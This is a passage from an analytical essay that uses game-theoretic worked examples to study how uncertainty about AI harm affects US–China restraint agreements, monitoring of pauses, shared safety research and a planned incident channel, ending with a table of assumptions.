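Reality is probably somewhere between this and the linear model. If each additional project adds to the chance that one of them fails, restraint works as self-protection. In that case, caution strengthens restraint when the probability of a catastrophe is low and can weaken it when the probability is high.

### Restraint that nobody can see

In the two-power agreement at A = 0.462, each power cuts its activity by half and gets 2 if the harm is mild or −1 if it is severe. A power that secretly carries on at the cap gets 5.5 or 1, and the power it deceives gets 0.5 or −4. So if neither power can see what the other is doing, both cheat.

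Even a small suspicion of cheating is enough to prevent the agreement. If each power thinks the other is more than about 8 percent likely to cheat, it prefers no agreement. At A = 1, the limit is about 3 percent. A cheated power is worst off when the harm is severe, which is the case very cautious powers care about most. Their caution therefore makes them fear being cheated as well as want an agreement.

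In Gan's model of a monitored pause, deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring as rivals become more alike. If the follower in his main example had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up instead of 12, and deterrence would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan counts the money and staff that monitoring requires but leaves out the danger of letting a rival's inspectors into data centres, which may matter more to a government that already suspects a trap.

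The present rivalry looks close. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

### Limits on development and shared research

Governments can cooperate on AI without limiting it, by funding safety research together, sharing testing methods and warning each other about accidents. Blomquist and colleagues treat the knowledge this work produces as a public good, for which uncertainty has the opposite effects.

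Suppose that a unit of research costs the country that pays for it 7 and is worth 3 or 6 to every country, depending on how well the research turns out, with the same odds as before. Each country can contribute at most one unit. Here is what happens to total effort at A = 0.462 when an outcome that everyone knew, with b equal to 4, becomes uncertain:

| | Two countries | Three or more countries |
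|---|---|---|
| Limits on development | Rises from 0 to 1 | Falls from 3 to 2 |
| Research that may turn out badly | Falls from 2 to 0.66 | Rises from 2 to 3 |

Because the research may disappoint, two cautious powers contribute only a third of a unit each. When more countries are available, that same reluctance gives another country a reason to join. All three then contribute in full, because together they gain overall even if the research turns out badly.

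Research, unlike limits on development, is open to countries that can't build frontier systems, so the right-hand column applies to it. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that technically advanced countries outside the main rivalry could act as safety entrepreneurs, although they note that the leading AI states are currently rivals. On this reasoning, many countries should be invited to join a research agreement, and the uncertainty of its results need not count against it. For an agreement on limits, the concern is that uncertainty will reduce membership as soon as a third country matters.

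The contrast disappears for research that insures against the harm from AI itself. Suppose the research works reliably but how harmful AI will be is uncertain. If two powers are running at the cap and a full contribution from both would remove all the harm, each unit of research is again worth 3 or 6 to each of them, but it is worth more when they are worse off. At a cost of 7, they contribute in full however cautious they are. At a cost of 10, risk-neutral powers contribute nothing, and powers with A = 0.462 contribute half a unit each, just as they would under limits on development.

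The planned US–China incident channel is also mostly insurance, because a warning helps most when the incident is severe, but it requires some effort at home. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other side. He expected the channel's survival to depend on how well it protected sensitive information. These are much smaller sacrifices than giving up half of AI development, which may be why the talks have started with the channel.

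Safety research can also make the public bad worse. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which some work that makes systems safer also makes them more capable. They count testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms as separable from capability. Technical work to make systems more reliable and do what people intend is much harder to separate. Suppose shared research of this kind raised each power's cap from 1 to 1.2. With no treaty limiting development, the average harm to each of two powers would rise from 8 to 9.6 if each unit of development remained as harmful as before. To prevent any increase, the research would have to make each unit at least a sixth less harmful. Under the two-power agreement at A = 0.462, total activity would stay at 1 because the members would cut by more. An agreement to share this kind of research is therefore safer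 alongside limits on development than in place of them.

### The assumptions and their verdicts

| Assumption | Does it hold for frontier AI? | Which way the prediction moves |
|---|---|---|
| Several countries can cause the harm | Fails while only two matter | Uncertainty can raise effort without losing members |
| No further country reaches the frontier (needed for the two-power result) | Uncertain | A third equal country brings back the loss of participation |
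| Full cooperation pays even if harm is mild | Disputed | If it fails with two powers, they restrain themselves only as insurance |
| A country acting alone always gains from the activity | Fits governments' conduct so far, but could fail in the severe case | Cautious countries hold back without a treaty |
| The gain doesn't depend on rivals | Fails | Joint restraint is cheaper and betrayal is worse; with three rivals, fewer may sign |
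| Value and harm are independent | Probably fails | Less effort if dangerous systems are more useful, more if they are less useful |
| Governments are risk-averse about the harm | Unproven | If they are risk-neutral, the basic result disappears |
| Countries are alike | Fails | One risk-neutral power can prevent a two-power agreement |
| Countries agree on the odds | Fails | The less worried country can block restraint |
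| Each country adds its own share of the harm | Weakens | If one outsider can cause all of it, participation is all or nothing |
| Restraint reduces the size of the harm and not its odds | Weakens | Caution helps most when the odds are small |
| Countries can see one another's effort | Fails without monitoring | A small suspicion of cheating prevents agreement |
| The treaty limits a harmful activity | Holds for development limits, but not for research that may fail | For such research, uncertainty lowers effort at a given membership and can attract members |
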